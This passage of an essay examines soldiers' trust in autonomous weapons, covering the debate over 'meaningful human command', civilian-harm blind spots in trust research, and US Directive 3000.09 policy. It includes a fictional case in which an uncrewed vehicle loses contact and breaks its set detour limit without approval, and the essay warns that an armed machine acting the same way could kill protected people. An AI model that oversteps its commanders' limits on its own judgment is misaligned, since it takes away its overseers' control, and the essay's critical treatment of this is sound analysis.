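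Roff and Danks accept that these machines don't have human beliefs or desires, so it is unclear what a soldier should understand about a machine's values. Danks answers that the soldier needs to know what the system prioritises and which actions are available to it. A squad leader could learn, for example, that an armed robot gives more weight to protecting her squad than to avoiding harm to bystanders, without having to believe that it cares about either.

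The third step is too strong for some machines. A scout robot might search the rooms in a different order every time but never leave the building or carry a weapon. The squad leader can't predict its route, but she can predict the limits of what it will do, and that may be enough. It isn't enough for a robot that decides who is hostile, because then she can't predict the decision to kill.

The mixed evidence on autonomy suggests that greater autonomy doesn't always reduce people's trust in a machine. The people who followed Robinette's robot in the smoke knew nothing about its priorities. Since people can trust a machine without a sound basis, Roff and Danks's argument works better as an account of when trust is justified than as a prediction of what soldiers will do.

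The triage experiments come closest to testing whether a machine's values matter to people. Priorities similar to their own made a small difference to medics' trust, but the medics were judging decisions about patients and not working beside a weapon.

Roff and Danks suggest three remedies and think armed forces may need all of them:

- A specialist could handle the machine, as some soldiers handle military dogs.
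- The whole unit could train with it, starting in basic training or on low-risk missions.
- Armed forces could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

A handler would learn a machine's behaviour better than anyone else, but a software update could suddenly change that behaviour. The handler might also grow attached to the machine, like the soldiers who wanted their own bomb-disposal robots back.

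Others would drop the word "trust". Balis and O'Neill cite critics who think it is misplaced because today's AI has no motives. They also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that engineers can build accountable systems and hold people responsible for failures. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean positive expectations of how a machine will behave, whatever its motives. Soldiers would still have to decide whether to rely on a machine even if they stopped using the word. In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Galliott (2018) accepts that trust matters but argues that military leaders wrongly treat it as a mainly technical problem.

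### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a different relationship between officers and machines. They are mainly responding to "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. They argue that constant oversight slows a machine down, requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and removes much of the benefit of autonomy.

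Hepworth and colleagues would treat the machine as many Western armies say they treat junior officers. Under this approach, called "mission command", a commander explains the purpose of a mission, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Between people, this depends on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust anyone, so they replace mutual trust with the commander's "confidence" that the machine will perform within set limits.

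The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt. She proposed "advance control directives", which set out beforehand what a weapon may do in various situations. She modelled them on the instructions some patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command instead.

They illustrate it with a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle can't get its message through to the commander, so it starts the detour without a reply. The commander approves the decision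 partway through the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

On a 40-minute journey, the vehicle would exceed its limit by only 48 seconds. Most people would want it to carry on, especially with an injured soldier on board. But the story tests the idea in a case where breaking a limit does little harm. An armed vehicle with the same freedom could lose contact, decide that its commander's purpose justified leaving its assigned area, and kill people the commander had meant to protect.

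The proposal is useful because it makes officers write down what a machine may decide and when it must ask, but it doesn't remove the problem of trust. The commander still has to judge whether the vehicle will interpret the order correctly and how it will behave when the radio fails. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that one-way trust in the machine may be enough in their story, provided it is reliable and people keep overseeing it. They offer no data from real missions, so nobody yet knows whether the proposal would help officers judge such a machine more accurately.

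### The people who never use the machine

Trust researchers mostly ask the people who use a machine whether they trust it. They rarely ask the people who could be harmed if, for example, a squad leader trusts an armed robot too much and it mistakes a family for gunmen.

A hypothetical example shows how an operator's trust can diverge from civilians' safety. An armed robot classifies 1,000 people, 50 of them gunmen and 950 civilians, and engineers can set it to be cautious or aggressive.

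| Setting | Gunmen missed (of 50) | Civilians marked as hostile (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 10 | 98.5% |
| Aggressive | 1 | 60 | 93.9% |

A squad leader who mainly wants to keep her soldiers alive has good reason to trust the aggressive setting more, because it misses fewer gunmen. Her trust could be perfectly calibrated to how well the robot protects her squad. She would then rate that setting higher on a questionnaire about her squad's safety, even though it endangers six times as many civilians.

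The Army's attempt at a weapons questionnaire has the same gap, since none of the battlefield actions Mezzacappa and colleagues list for it is about avoiding harm to civilians. The triage experiments have a similar limit. Researchers asked medics whether they would delegate to an AI, but did not ask wounded patients whether they would accept its decisions.

Soldiers do take civilians into account, however. The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted AI more when it killed fewer civilians. Soldiers also have legal duties to civilians and may have to answer for their deaths. But an operator in battle may never learn how many civilians died, in which case she can't adjust her trust in response.

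Armed forces also consider civilian harm outside trust research. Bloomberg reported that the revised American targeting doctrine has new material on reducing such harm. The Pentagon approved the revision weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not tell whether the doctrine reflected lessons from the Iran war, and the strike is not by itself evidence about AI.

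Researchers could partly fix the problem by recording how often operators accept a wrong "hostile" label and reporting this separately from missed gunmen. They could also count trust in a machine that endangers civilians as overtrust, even if the machine protects the squad. Neither change would give civilians a say in whether the machine is used near their homes, and neither would public surveys unless they reached those civilians.

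### The case for studying trust

Defenders of the research reply that too little trust can also kill people, including civilians. Suppose a robot recognises 97 civilians in 100 and the squad recognises 90. If the squad ignores the robot because of one memorable mistake, it will misidentify ten civilians in 100 instead of three. Research that helped the squad judge the robot correctly would protect civilians as well as soldiers.

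Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that designers have a moral duty to build AI that prevents humanitarian errors and friendly fire. One example would be a missile designed not to hit hospitals. Such AI would save nobody if the crew distrusted it and switched it off, as pilots might switch off a collision-avoidance system that interrupts them too often.

But a preference for people over machines isn't always undertrust. Macdonald and Schneider found in a survey that soldiers wanted crewed aircraft when troops were under fire, but wrote in War on the Rocks that they had not tried to find out whether this preference was correct. It could lead to more deaths if drones would have done the job as well or better, or prevent deaths if a pilot would have noticed something the drone missed. Defenders of trust research need evidence of performance before they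 call soldiers too distrustful, and critics need it before they call them too trusting.

Testing can provide this evidence. Recommendations published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) include testing military AI in realistic and harsh conditions, covering unusual cases, and continuing to test after a system enters service. Under these recommendations, testers would also say in advance how far they will rely on simulation and how they will check its accuracy. According to *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics and AI, Britain's JSP 936 policy requires armed forces to keep evaluating AI systems throughout their working lives. The Pentagon published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) for testing machines during development.

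Unlike an apology or a friendly voice, a test can reveal that a machine doesn't deserve trust. Engineers can then repair it, or commanders can refuse to use it. But testing works only if people are willing to act on a bad result, and finding a rare failure may take thousands of trials. Testers also need to measure how often the machine wrongly marks civilians as targets. Whether armed forces must do any of this depends on policy.

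### What American weapons policy requires

The Pentagon first issued the main American rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon included failures in how people and machines interact, so overtrust was a concern from the start.

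The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires the following:

- Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains. This can't mean that a person approves every shot, because the definition covers weapons that choose targets by themselves.
- Procedures must ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within geographical limits and allows people to stop it, according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026).
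- Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it meets specific exemptions. The U.S. Department of Defense describes this as an addition to the testing and review that all weapons with autonomous functions need.

The reviews could stop an untrustworthy weapon, but little public evidence shows how they work. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, DefenseScoop spent months asking how the department was carrying out the reviews and got little information.

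An official called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they now had a clear procedure to follow. A clear procedure can make weapons both safer and easier to approve, so the critics' charge applies to policy as well as research.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and required the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September, but in late 2026 it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a revised version.

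Gallego worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgement. He described this as a risk to American servicemembers, allies and partners, so even in this warning he emphasised the people who use the weapons and fight beside them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update of the definitions. The definitions matter because a weapon needs the extra review only if it counts as autonomous.

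Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article also says the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

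Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent reported on 2 December that an internal memo had then set near-term deadlines for establishing it (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

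### The Center for Calibrated Trust

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop standard tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy and whether people's trust in them is accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute coordinates the center. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* put the initial funding at about $20 million, well over twice the expected cost of the Air Force's 2015 contract.

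Kim Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, wanted to bring researchers, testers and buyers together and give companies common standards. She planned to start with table-top exercises and use soldiers' comments to design simulations. She spoke a day after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The centre therefore had reason to look for ways to build trust quickly, and also to find out which machines were trustworthy.

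As its name indicates, the centre aims to calibrate trust, and its work covers the machine as well as the operator. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, a set of third-party notes, describes a guidebook that Mellinger and colleagues published in April 2025. The guidebook gives advice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and emphasises both "system trustworthiness and operator trust".

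The results for soldiers are less advanced. The Army team working for the centre doubted that its own questionnaire measured trust clearly. The team was also relying on future funding to finish interpreting its data. Sablon had hoped to continue the funding in 2025, but the centre's status in late 2026 is unclear.

The centre can recommend how to test weapons, while the directive requires senior officials to review them before they reach soldiers. If the revised directive allows less testing, operators will know less about when their weapons fail, and better questionnaires can't make up for that.
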